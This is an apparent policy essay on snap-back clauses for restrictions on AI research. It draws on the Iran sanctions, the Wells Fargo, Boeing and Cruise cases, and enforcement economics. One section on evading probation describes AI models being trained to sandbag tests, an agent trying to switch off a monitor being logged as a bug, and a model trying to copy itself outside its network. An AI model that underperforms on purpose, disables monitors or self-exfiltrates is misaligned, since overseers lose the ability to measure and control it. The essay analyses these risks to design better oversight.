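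On 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), with nine against and two abstentions. It fell five votes short of the nine needed to pass, so the European and American votes against it did not count as vetoes. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months by the same margin. Several members that voted no, including Slovenia and Sierra Leone, objected that it required nothing concrete of Iran, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight GMT between 27 and 28 September.

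Both sides had been prepared to accept an extension of about six months, but they disagreed about the conditions. The sanctions would return if they failed to agree, so the Europeans only had to wait, while Iran's allies needed nine votes to pass an extension on their terms.

### The year after

The G7 governments welcomed the return of the sanctions and said they were implementing them (G7, 2025). The European Union also reimposed its own nuclear sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025). Iran called the process illegal and insisted that the resolution would end on 18 October as planned. Russia's ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Guterres, who had taken no action in 2020, went ahead this time and proposed members for a panel of experts to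 monitor the sanctions.

Russia and China then used their ordinary powers to obstruct enforcement. The Council never approved the experts for the panel that monitors the sanctions. On 10 September 2026 the two countries again refused to recognise the committee that oversees the sanctions, which effectively blocked its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A week later they vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The sanctions remain legally in force, and France has raised the possibility of a monitoring team outside the UN (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). A similar team was set up for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions there in 2024.

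Resolution 2231 protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but it did not protect the bodies that monitor the sanctions. The committee had lapsed during the relief, and the panel needed new members and a yearly renewal, so both depended on the cooperation of governments that opposed the snapback. The equivalent mistake for a restriction on AI research would be to dismiss the auditors when the restriction ends. If a regulator had to hire auditors again and negotiate access after a breach, it could formally restore the limit but have no way to tell whether the company was obeying it.

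Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not hold talks on monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack it, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes, and has been unable to verify the stock since.

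Snapback is not entirely to blame for this. Iran had shut out the inspectors before the notice, and a new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more attacks on nuclear facilities. But the sanctions did not restore access. Iran had also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. It apparently has not left, since Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was still describing access as Iran's "legal obligation" in October.

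### Why the notice came so late

Snapback worked as its drafters intended in one respect, because Russia and China opposed it but could not stop it. But the E3 gave notice six years after Iran's first breaches. They did not lack evidence, since they counted more than 60 IAEA reports documenting the breaches over that period. By the time the sanctions returned, the three governments said that Iran had about ten times the amount of highly enriched uranium at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made.

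The Europeans probably waited mainly because using the clause would have ended the deal. Britain said in August 2020 that snapback would be incompatible with its efforts to preserve the deal, and the Europeans spent 2021 and 2022 trying to bring the United States and Iran back into it. Those efforts were reasonable while they had a chance of success. But each further breach by Iran was small compared with losing the whole deal, so there was never an obvious time to give notice.

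The threat also had little force after 2018. Davenport told Just Security that the return of UN sanctions would have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal allowed. The restored resolutions did ban enrichment and arms transfers, including Iran's supply of drones to Russia, but Iran had already lost most of the money that snapback was supposed to put at risk. Similarly, if one regulator has already cut off an AI company's government contracts or chips, another's threat to reimpose a research limit may have little effect.

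The expiry date forced the E3 to decide. They wrote in August 2025 that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a reliable agreement to replace them. Davenport thought they were in a tough position, since Russia and China would probably have blocked any new sanctions after October. If the clause had lasted until 2030, the E3 might well have waited longer.

Iran went from 3.67% to 60% enrichment while the threat of snapback was in force, so any deterrence from the threat was weak. Iran might have gone further or faster without it, but nobody can observe that.

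### The cost of a standing threat

A threat to reimpose sanctions also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A foreign company thinking of building a factory in Iran in 2016 had to consider that any one of six governments could start a process to bring the sanctions back in 30 days, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the factory. If the company put the chance of reimposition at 5% a year, the relief would have a 90% chance of surviving a two-year supply contract but only a 60% chance of surviving the ten years that a factory might need to pay for itself. At 10% a year, the figures are 81% and 35%. On this argument, the clause weakened the relief most for long-term investment, where Iran needed it most, and so gave Iran less reason to keep the deal.

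Iran complained that the promised economic benefits never arrived, but it mostly blamed the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it. The United States did not need snapback to reimpose its own sanctions, which did far more damage to trade than the UN clause. The Europeans set up a payment mechanism, INSTEX, to support business with Iran. It is therefore hard to tell how much investment the UN clause deterred, and its effect after 2018 was probably small compared with that of American policy.

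The reply to this argument is that Iran would have received no sanctions relief without the clause. When the Council adopted the resolution in 2015, the American representative pointed to the "snap-back" system as the answer to non-compliance, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Without it, Russia or China could have blocked Western governments from restoring the sanctions they were giving up. Those governments probably would not have agreed to that, although no one can prove it. Iran had reasons to play the clause down. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* notes that the deal never uses the word "snapback", which would have been hard for Iran to sell at home.

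If both arguments are right, it makes sense to keep the threat but make it more predictable. An investor who knows which breaches would bring back which sanctions can estimate the risk better than one who has to guess what six governments will do. In AI, deterring some investment could even be useful, because a company that hesitates to build its business around a temporary research allowance has less to lose if the regulator withdraws it. But the company may also hesitate to hire safety researchers on long contracts, and it has a reason to use the allowance quickly while it lasts.

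### Five choices for the drafter

Resolution 2231 let each party to the Iran nuclear deal trigger snapback on its own judgement, which made the power hard to block. This was reasonably safe because a government that gave notice risked losing the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. A rival AI company with the same power would gain from slowing a competitor, so a regulator or an outside auditor would be a better choice. More than one body should probably hold the power, in case one is too cautious or too close to the company. The rule also needs to state what ends a body's right to give notice and name someone to settle disputes about that right within days, because in both 2020 and 2025 opponents of snapback argued that the governments invoking it had lost the right to do so.

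**What happens if nobody acts.** There are three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who has to win a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relief lasts until an official withdraws it, as in the June 2026 letters to Anthropic | Relief continues | Those who want the restriction back |
| Relief lapses after a notice unless renewed, as in Resolution 2231 | Relief continues until a notice, then ends | Those who want relief, once someone has given notice |
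| Relief lapses on fixed dates unless renewed | Relief ends | Those who want relief, every time |

Fixed renewal dates would have gotten around the Europeans' reluctance to give notice, because the relief could have ended without it. But they would have allowed the United States to end the relief alone at the first renewal after it left the deal in 2018, when Iran was still complying. Renewal dates are safer where one regulator decides and must give reasons, but an ordinary delay at the regulator could shut down a company's research. One solution is to let the relaxed rules continue for a few weeks past the date while the regulator finishes an overdue review.

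The 30-day notice period gave Iran enough time to negotiate the Cairo agreement but was too short for anyone to verify that Iran was keeping it. A notice period should be at least long enough to check whether the demanded remedy has been carried out. In AI research, however, a longer notice period benefits the company, which keeps whatever it learns in the meantime. At METR's November pace, time horizons would grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.5-fold in 65 days, the length of the Iranian procedure including the dispute stage. A regulator could avoid rewarding delay by restoring the earlier limit on the day of the notice and lifting it again if the company proves its case. The company would then be restricted during false alarms, so this approach suits confirmed serious incidents better than doubtful statistics.

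**When the clause expires.** The Iran deal set a fixed date for its last step. Its eight-year stage could come early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but only snapback could stop a stage from arriving on time. The arms embargo therefore expired in 2020 and the missile limits in 2023, while Iran was openly in breach. An AI rule could require both a date and a condition. For example, the power to reimpose restrictions could end only after three years have passed and outside assessors have found that the company has met its commitments. If the assessors cannot agree, the company may face the threat of reimposition indefinitely, which is a reason to choose a condition they can test.

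**Whether one violation restores everything.** A notice under Resolution 2231 brought back all six earlier resolutions, whether the breach was a slightly oversized stockpile or a secret bomb programme. The Council could have voted for something milder, but only with nine votes and no veto. The deal did allow each government to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", and the Europeans responded in this limited way in 2023 by keeping some national sanctions. They had no such partial option at the UN, and for six years they did not send a notice.

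The blunter rule avoided a dispute over which sanctions matched which breach. Russia could have contested every step, and the argument might have lasted past the expiry date. A regulator can also avoid that argument by fixing its responses in advance. For example, a company that missed two fortnightly compute reports in a row could be returned to the previous rung, and one that secretly used a banned model for research could be returned to the strictest. The smaller penalty would be easier for the regulator to impose, so a company would have more reason to expect it.

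## How firms behave on probation: licences restored on conditions

Regulators can demand far more evidence from a bank or an aircraft maker than the IAEA could from Iran, because a company that shut out its inspectors could not stay in business. Three American companies have faced such demands since 2018. Wells Fargo took seven years to satisfy its regulator, and regulators are lifting Boeing's restrictions in stages. Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its permits partly because it left details out of its account of an accident, and never got them back.

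### Wells Fargo

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing its assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, which National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts at $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk.

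The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) measured assets as an average over two quarters, so one unusual quarter would not by itself put the bank in breach. A cap on research compute should probably not copy this. A company limited to an average of 10% over two months could use nothing in the first and 20% in the second, which might be enough for a training run the limit was meant to prevent.

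To have the cap removed, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, and carry them out. Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve then had to review the result. The order required this review by 30 September 2018, though officials could extend the deadline. The Federal Reserve removed the cap on 30 May 2025, after the outside review and its own assessment (2025) of the bank's risk management.

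Unlike the Iran deal's arms embargo, the cap on Wells Fargo's assets had no expiry date, so the bank could not wait it out. The cap also cost the bank more each year as rivals expanded. These are good reasons to think the cap pushed the bank to reform, although it also had new management and more than a dozen other regulatory orders to satisfy.

The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* ended the cap but left the rest of the cease and desist order in force. The first outside review had assessed whether the bank had made the improvements. A second, after the improvements had become part of ordinary business, assessed whether they worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole order on 5 March 2026, once the bank had completed both reviews. An AI regulator could also use two reviews, easing a compute limit after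 the first and keeping auditors and reporting duties until the second.

In the nine months between the two decisions, the Federal Reserve could have imposed new limits if it was dissatisfied with the bank's progress, but the cap would not have returned automatically. Wells Fargo had also waived its right to challenge the original order in court. Since March, the Federal Reserve would need a new order to impose limits, and the bank could contest it. By the end of 2025 the bank's assets had reached $2.08 trillion, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, about 7% above the old limit.

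### Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. On 24 January the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024), which regulates American aircraft makers, announced that it would not let Boeing increase 737 MAX production until it was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. In practice this limited Boeing to 38 aircraft a month.

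The FAA gathered most of the evidence itself. It spent six weeks auditing Boeing and a supplier and found failures in how they controlled manufacturing and stored parts. It put more inspectors in the factories and required a plan from Boeing within 90 days. Senior officials then met the company every week to review its performance figures, according to the agency's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). When the plan arrived, the agency's head, Michael Whitaker, called it the start of a new chapter of oversight and repeated that production would not rise "until we're satisfied" (Whitaker, *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*).

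The first increase, to 42 a month, came in October 2025 after further inspections (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Boeing passed the review for 47 a month in May 2026. According to AviationPros, it had tested its production system at that rate before the review began. It plans further increases of five, about six months apart. Boeing's case suggests that a large company can run a trial like the one proposed earlier for new AI models without much delay.

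A company may take months to speed up after it gets permission. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that in September Boeing was still struggling to hold 47 aircraft a month because wing production had lagged. If a regulator had started a six-month probation on the day of the approval, much of the record would have covered production below the new rate. Similarly, an AI company allowed to spend 10% of its compute on research might spend 6% for months while it hired staff or waited for chips. Its probation should count only the weeks in which it operates near the new limit.

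Boeing has opened a fourth 737 line in Everett, Washington, but must complete a separate FAA audit before the line starts deliveries and speeds up, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*. A regulator could treat a new data centre or AI model the same way.

The FAA used a cleverer test to decide whether Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It had taken this job from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings about production quality, and it returned the whole job to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

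The alternation let the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they would have recorded fewer problems than government inspectors did on similar aircraft. An AI regulator could alternate with a company in reviewing the logs of its AI agents, or have both review the same random sample. The company must not be able to choose which logs fall in which week, or it could keep the ones that show problems for its own reviewers.

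The FAA has not published a threshold at which Boeing would have to cut production back to 42 or 38 aircraft a month. The agency can act under its general powers, but Boeing and its customers have no rule for predicting when it would.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

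On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. According to CBS News, the two main grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision; the missing detail was the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

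The California DMV's suspension of Cruise had "no set time", according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and would decide whether the company had met the requirements. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could have rebuilt its record under stricter conditions. It had only begun to do so when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A month earlier, Cruise had admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, and had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

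The fine was minor compared with the loss of the permits. The department might have suspended them for the accident alone, but the omission left it no reason to trust anything else Cruise reported. Regulators usually get most of their evidence about a company on probation from the company itself.

| | Wells Fargo | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator limited | Total assets, from 2018 | Monthly production, from 2024 | Driverless testing and service, from 2023 |
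| Evidence for release | Accepted plans, carried out and reviewed | Audits, inspections, performance figures | Requirements set by the department, never met |
| Who checked | Outside experts, then the Federal Reserve | FAA inspectors | California DMV |
| Steps back | One, with other duties kept for nine months | 38 to 42 to 47 so far | None |
| What could restore the limit | A new order | FAA's general powers, no published trigger | Not applicable |

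### Why firms comply while someone is watching

The economist Winston Harrington modelled firms on probation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). He wanted to explain why most firms seemed to comply with American pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were small and rare. In his model, a regulator inspects one group of firms lightly and another strictly. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back.

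Let *c* be the cost of complying for one quarter, *p* and *q* the chances of inspection each quarter in the light and strict groups, and *F* the fine for a violation in the strict group, with no fine in the light one. Let *u* be the chance that a passed inspection earns release, and β the value today of a dollar next quarter. A firm in the strict group complies if

*c* ≤ *qF* × [1 + β*qu* / (1 − β + β*p*)].

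Without the square bracket, this is the ordinary rule that a firm complies when compliance costs less than the expected fine. The bracket is the extra leverage from the prospect of release.

Suppose compliance costs $1 million a quarter, the largest legal fine is also $1 million, and β is 0.95. Each quarter, inspectors visit 10% of the light group and 50% of the strict group. The expected fine in the strict group is $500,000, so the fine alone would not make the firm comply. If every passed inspection earns release, the term in brackets is about 4.3, and the firm would comply at any cost up to about $2.1 million.

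However, the firm complies only to leave the strict group. Once back in the light group, it breaks the rules until an inspector catches it, so it spends a sixth of its time in the strict group and complies only then. Making release harder keeps it there longer. If one in three passed inspections earns release, the firm complies 37.5% of the time. But if only one in four does, release is too remote to be worth the effort, and the firm stops complying. A regulator that sets an AI company a vague or nearly unreachable release criterion risks the company not complying either.

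Good behaviour under strict inspection is weak evidence of good behaviour after release. In this version of the model, the threat of returning to strict inspection never makes a firm in the light group comply, because the worst it faces is paying the same compliance cost later.

Reimposing a limit on AI research would be harsher, since the company would lose research as well as having to comply. In the example, a firm would comply even in the light group if each quarter under the restriction cost it at least $5.5 million in lost research. If inspectors visited the light group as often as the strict one, $1.1 million a quarter would be enough. So a regulator that keeps inspecting after it relaxes a limit can rely on a much smaller threat.

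The evidence for the model is mixed. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested it on volunteers in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006) and found that compliance moved in the predicted direction, but less sharply than the model implies. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle questioned the original puzzle in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation: Is There Really a Paradox?* (2006), using Norwegian records in which small violations were common and serious ones rare. Some firms comply because they think they should or because they fear for their reputation. But a regulator cannot tell in advance which firms these are, so it should plan for the kind of firm Harrington describes.

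### Swift and certain penalties

The regulator in Harrington's model acts on every violation it finds, but real regulators often let several pass and then punish severely. Criminal courts have instead tested a small, immediate penalty for every violation, which is close to an automatic snap-back.

Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) in 2004. People on probation, mostly with drug problems, heard a warning in court and then phoned a hotline each weekday to learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment went to jail, usually for a few days. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial with 493 probationers in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009):

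| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

The US Department of Justice then funded a larger trial, with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore, Doris MacKenzie and colleagues reported in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) that arrests for drug offences fell, but arrests overall did not fall significantly. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to do better than ordinary supervision for most moderate- and high-risk probationers.

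Supporters of HOPE blamed the way the four sites ran the programme, particularly the lack of a judge as committed as Alm. That is possible, but the researchers rated the sites' implementation as very good to excellent. Differences in ordinary probation are another likely explanation. In Hawaii before HOPE, officers often let many violations go before asking a judge to act, so swift penalties were a large change. Places that already supervised people more closely had less to gain.

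The four-site trial is the better guide because it was larger and more varied, and it weakens the case that automatic penalties deter violations on their own. Companies may respond better than these probationers did, since a board can weigh a penalty more calmly than someone with an addiction. But for companies too, the effect probably depends on how well regulators already enforce the rules. An automatic snap-back would add most where officials now hesitate for months, and little where a regulator already has auditors on site and acts on what they find. HOPE also depended on a urine test that was hard to cheat, so an automatic rule that relies on a company's own incident count would be much less reliable.

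### How a company could pass probation without being safe

In June 2023 the FAA told Boeing's 737 factory that inspectors were coming. Managers then had about 80% of some 60 badly stored parts, including rudders, moved out of sight, according to allegations by Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator there, in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). Mohawk also alleges that two months later a manager repeated an order to delete records of defective parts. These are one employee's claims about events before the production cap. But the same report shows that in May 2024, with the cap in force, only 47% of Boeing employees surveyed responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

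In Harrington's model, concealment weakens the incentive to comply by more than the lost fines alone, because a firm that hides a violation also passes the inspection, which may earn it release from probation. If inspectors in the example miss half of violations, the most the firm would pay to comply falls from about $2.1 million a quarter to about $400,000, so it would cheat rather than comply.

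An AI company whose freedom depends on its indicators could hide incidents, for example by classifying an agent's attempt to switch off a monitor as a software bug or by searching its logs less carefully. This could happen without anyone ordering a cover-up, because engineers who know that the company will lose its research allowance after one more incident may read an ambiguous log generously.

A company could also postpone its riskiest experiments until probation ends, or leave a strong new model unused and untested for the last month so that the regulator judges the company on its older model. Some of this delay is harmless or even useful, but the regulator would then ease the limit based on evidence that left out the main risk. The AI Futures Project raises a related problem with a full pause, which is that a company could use its existing models to generate and stockpile training data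 beforehand, then train on it when the pause ends.

Research can also move outside the company. Under an external-inference floor, an outside firm could buy access to the model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back. The company would record that compute as service to a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' use of their models. Auditors would have to trace where training data came from, which gets harder with each intermediary.

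Finally, a company could make its models underperform in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It could train a model to do badly on tasks that resemble AI research, or give it poor tools and too little time. The second method is harder to prove, because testers often disagree about how much help a model needs to show its full ability.

### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Embedded auditors would work inside the company with the access of trusted employees, which would make it much harder to hide parts before an inspection. The FAA moved in this direction when it put more inspectors on Boeing's factory floors. But auditors who spend months with the staff depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. Companies will also press auditors for approval, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is hard to build an institution that withstands this pressure. Rotating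 auditors and having the regulator pay them would help. It would also help to let auditors take concerns to the regulator without the company's approval, since Anthropic cut much of the best evidence from METR's public report.

**Whistleblowers** see what auditors miss, and the AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and legal protection might be enough to verify compute limits if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Boeing's record shows that it matters a lot who receives a complaint. Mohawk's internal report went to the managers it was about, and the allegation about the hidden parts reached the Senate subcommittee 11 months after the inspection, far too late for a twelve-week probation. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, complained directly to the FAA in January 2017, and by March the agency had confirmed that the plant had lost track of 53 defective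 parts. His claim that Boeing had retaliated was still in litigation seven years later, which would discourage others from reporting.

AI companies need a direct line to the regulator for the same reason, but the line may become less useful over time. An aircraft factory has thousands of people who might notice a red-painted scrap part on the production line. If AI agents do most of the research, few employees may know what happened in a given week, and an agent would have to be willing and able to report a problem.

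**Tests on internal models** are meant to catch a company that holds back its strongest system. The regulator would need a list of every large training run, which it could check against the compute logs, and the right to test a model before the company released it or used it for research. The AI Futures Project suggests detecting sandbagging by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. AI auditors could also read the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

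The group thinks that both methods would probably work, but either can mislead. Extra training can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had, and a company would say that the training had taught the skill. A model that jumps to expert level after a few examples, however, probably had the skill already. Auditing AIs might miss a trick that their own developers had not foreseen, and they could not see work done on undeclared chips.

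**Lighter penalties for self-reported incidents** give companies less reason to hide them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a person will report a violation if the penalty for doing so is slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose a company loses twelve weeks of research if a hidden incident is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 40%. Hiding the incident means losing 4.8 weeks on average, so the company will report it only if the penalty for reporting is shorter than that. If the penalty for concealment is a full year, the average loss rises to about 21 weeks, and the regulator can impose a substantial penalty on reported incidents without discouraging reports.

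American aviation has offered leniency for self-reporting since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar exception matters for AI, because a regulator may reimpose a restriction either to punish a company or because its models have become dangerous, and honesty is a reason for leniency only in the first case. If a company reports that its newest model tried to copy itself outside the company's network, the regulator should still stop the company from using that model for research. The regulator could reward the report by not restricting the company's other models and by reviewing the ban sooner.

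A snap-back rule that counts incidents discourages honest reporting, because each report brings the trigger closer. The rule could leave out minor incidents that the company reports within, say, three days, and return the company to the strictest stage if auditors find that it deliberately hid a serious one. Companies would then be tempted to flood the regulator with trivial reports, or to describe a serious incident as minor. Auditors can check a random sample of reports against the logs, which takes much less work than finding every incident themselves.

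## What reimposition can and cannot undo

Reimposing a restriction may not bring back the earlier situation. After California closed indoor dining again in late 2020, infections eventually fell, because most people recover within weeks and the closures reduced new cases. If the FAA cut Boeing's limit from 47 aircraft a month to 42, the lower limit would apply to the next month's production, and the agency could order airlines to inspect the aircraft they already had.

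Both restrictions act on something that has to keep happening. The results of AI research accumulate, which makes it closer to Iran's nuclear programme, whose scientists still knew what they had learned after the old rules came back.

### What Iran kept

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In the table, the first three estimates are from the Arms Control Association (2021) and the last two from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

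| When | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before talks on the nuclear deal | 2–3 months |
| While Iran kept to the deal | About 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

In early 2022, while diplomats were trying to restore the Iran nuclear deal, the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* (2022) assessed, breach by breach, how much of Iran's progress a return to the old limits would reverse. Within about three months, Iran could ship its surplus uranium abroad or dilute it, and could dismantle its advanced centrifuges and store them under the inspectors' seal. But it would still know how well those centrifuges worked, and it would keep its new experience of making uranium metal, which a bomb's core requires.

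American officials concluded that a restored deal would leave a breakout time of less than a year. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence official cited by the Congressional Research Service, explained that knowledge shortens it, because without the experience gained since 2019 Iran would probably have used less efficient centrifuges in a dash for a bomb. JINSA, an American group critical of the deal, estimated a breakout time of 6.5 months (JINSA 2022). Its estimate relies heavily on the machines in storage. About 1,850 advanced centrifuges could do the work of nearly 8,000 basic ones, and the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 basic ones.

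The Arms Control Association expected only a slight effect, partly because inspectors would notice at once if Iran took the machines out of storage. The two views can be reconciled, since inspectors might raise the alarm on the first day and other governments would then have about six months to act. According to Iran International's *US Officials*, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, thought six months would be enough, but he also said that nothing in a restored deal would make up for Iran's new knowledge. After a snap-back, an AI regulator faces the same question of whether it still has enough time to stop a company before it reaches a dangerous capability.

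The talks failed, so nobody could test these estimates. The snapback of September 2025 did not remove the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60%. Israeli intelligence reportedly judged that Iran could still restart enrichment (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

Bombing probably did more than the sanctions to stop Iran's enrichment, since the American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that it had not resumed. But Bunn (2026) estimated in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that Iran still had enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency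 inspect.

### What an AI company would keep

An AI company on a lighter rung gains some things that a regulator can take back and others that it can't.

| Gain | Does a snap-back recover it? |
|---|---|
| Trained model weights | Partly: the company can lock up or delete its own copies, but not copies that others have |
| Algorithmic discoveries | No |
| Generated training data | Partly, if auditors know where all of it is |
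| Staff skill | No, though some of it leaves with the staff |
| Customer contracts | No: a limit on research leaves them in force |
| Compute in place | The share used for research, within days; the chips themselves, almost never |

A company can take a model offline within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it still knows how it made the model and could make it again with fewer mistakes. Other companies may also have trained their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distillation.

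Algorithmic discoveries matter most because they weaken the restored limit. Suppose a company learns to get 1.5 times as much research from each chip during a relaxation. If the regulator then restores the old 10% limit on research compute, the company can do as much research as it previously could with 15%. To restore the old effect, the regulator would have to set the limit at about 6.7%. A snap-back clause should therefore let the regulator set a limit tighter than the original one. The company will object that this punishes efficiency, so the clause needs to specify in advance how auditors will measure the gain.

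A restored limit still holds a company back, even if less than before, because its researchers need equipment to use what they know. Iran's scientists could not enrich uranium without centrifuges, and AI researchers cannot train a very large model without a lot of compute.

### Measuring retained progress

The advance that a company keeps because a regulator acted late depends on how fast it was working and how long the delay was:

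retained progress = *s* × (*d* + *n*)

Here *s* is the company's research speed as a multiple of the pace before AI began to accelerate the work, *d* is the number of days from the start of the problem to its detection, and *n* is the number of days from detection until the restriction takes effect again. The company also keeps what it learned between the relaxation and the start of the problem, but the regulator accepted that when it eased the rule.

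Suppose a company does research at three times ordinary speed, the regulator takes 60 days to detect a problem, and the rule requires 30 days' notice before restrictions return. The company would keep 3 × 90 = 270 days of progress, or about nine months of ordinary research. Three times is the top of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic in October. METR's central estimate, about two times, would give six months.

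| Speed | Days to detect | Days of notice | Retained progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 270 days |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 180 days |
| 3 | 14 | 30 | 132 days |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 42 days |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 180 days |

Detection may take longer than sixty days. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a problem in OpenAI's model training that went unnoticed for months and came to light only after an incident outside the company. If detection took four months, the company in the example would keep 450 days of progress.

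The formula also assumes a steady speed. If the company's speed doubled smoothly during the 90 days, from three to six times the ordinary speed, it would keep about 390 days of progress instead of 270. A regulator will often not know when a problem began, but it could count from the last clean test, which would give the company a reason to want frequent testing.

A regulator can't undo the 270 days' worth of progress a company made in 90 days, but it can slow the company's later research. If the regulator had expected research to proceed at ordinary speed, the company would be 180 days ahead of plan. At half speed, it would lose half a day of that lead every day, so it would take about a year to return to the planned schedule. That year would help people working on safeguards only if rivals weren't racing ahead in the meantime.

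### Progress stored up during a restriction

A restriction can also lead to faster progress once it ends. The AI Futures Project sees this as the main weakness of a full pause, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Existing chips would also remain, and more would arrive every month.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when a regulator limits research to 5% of it, and its compute doubles every year. Two years later it has 400 units and uses 20 for research. If the regulator then raised the limit to 60%, research compute would rise to 240 units almost immediately. With research labour held constant, the formula in Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic implies that progress would become about three times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times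 as fast, which implies a speedup of nearly six times here.

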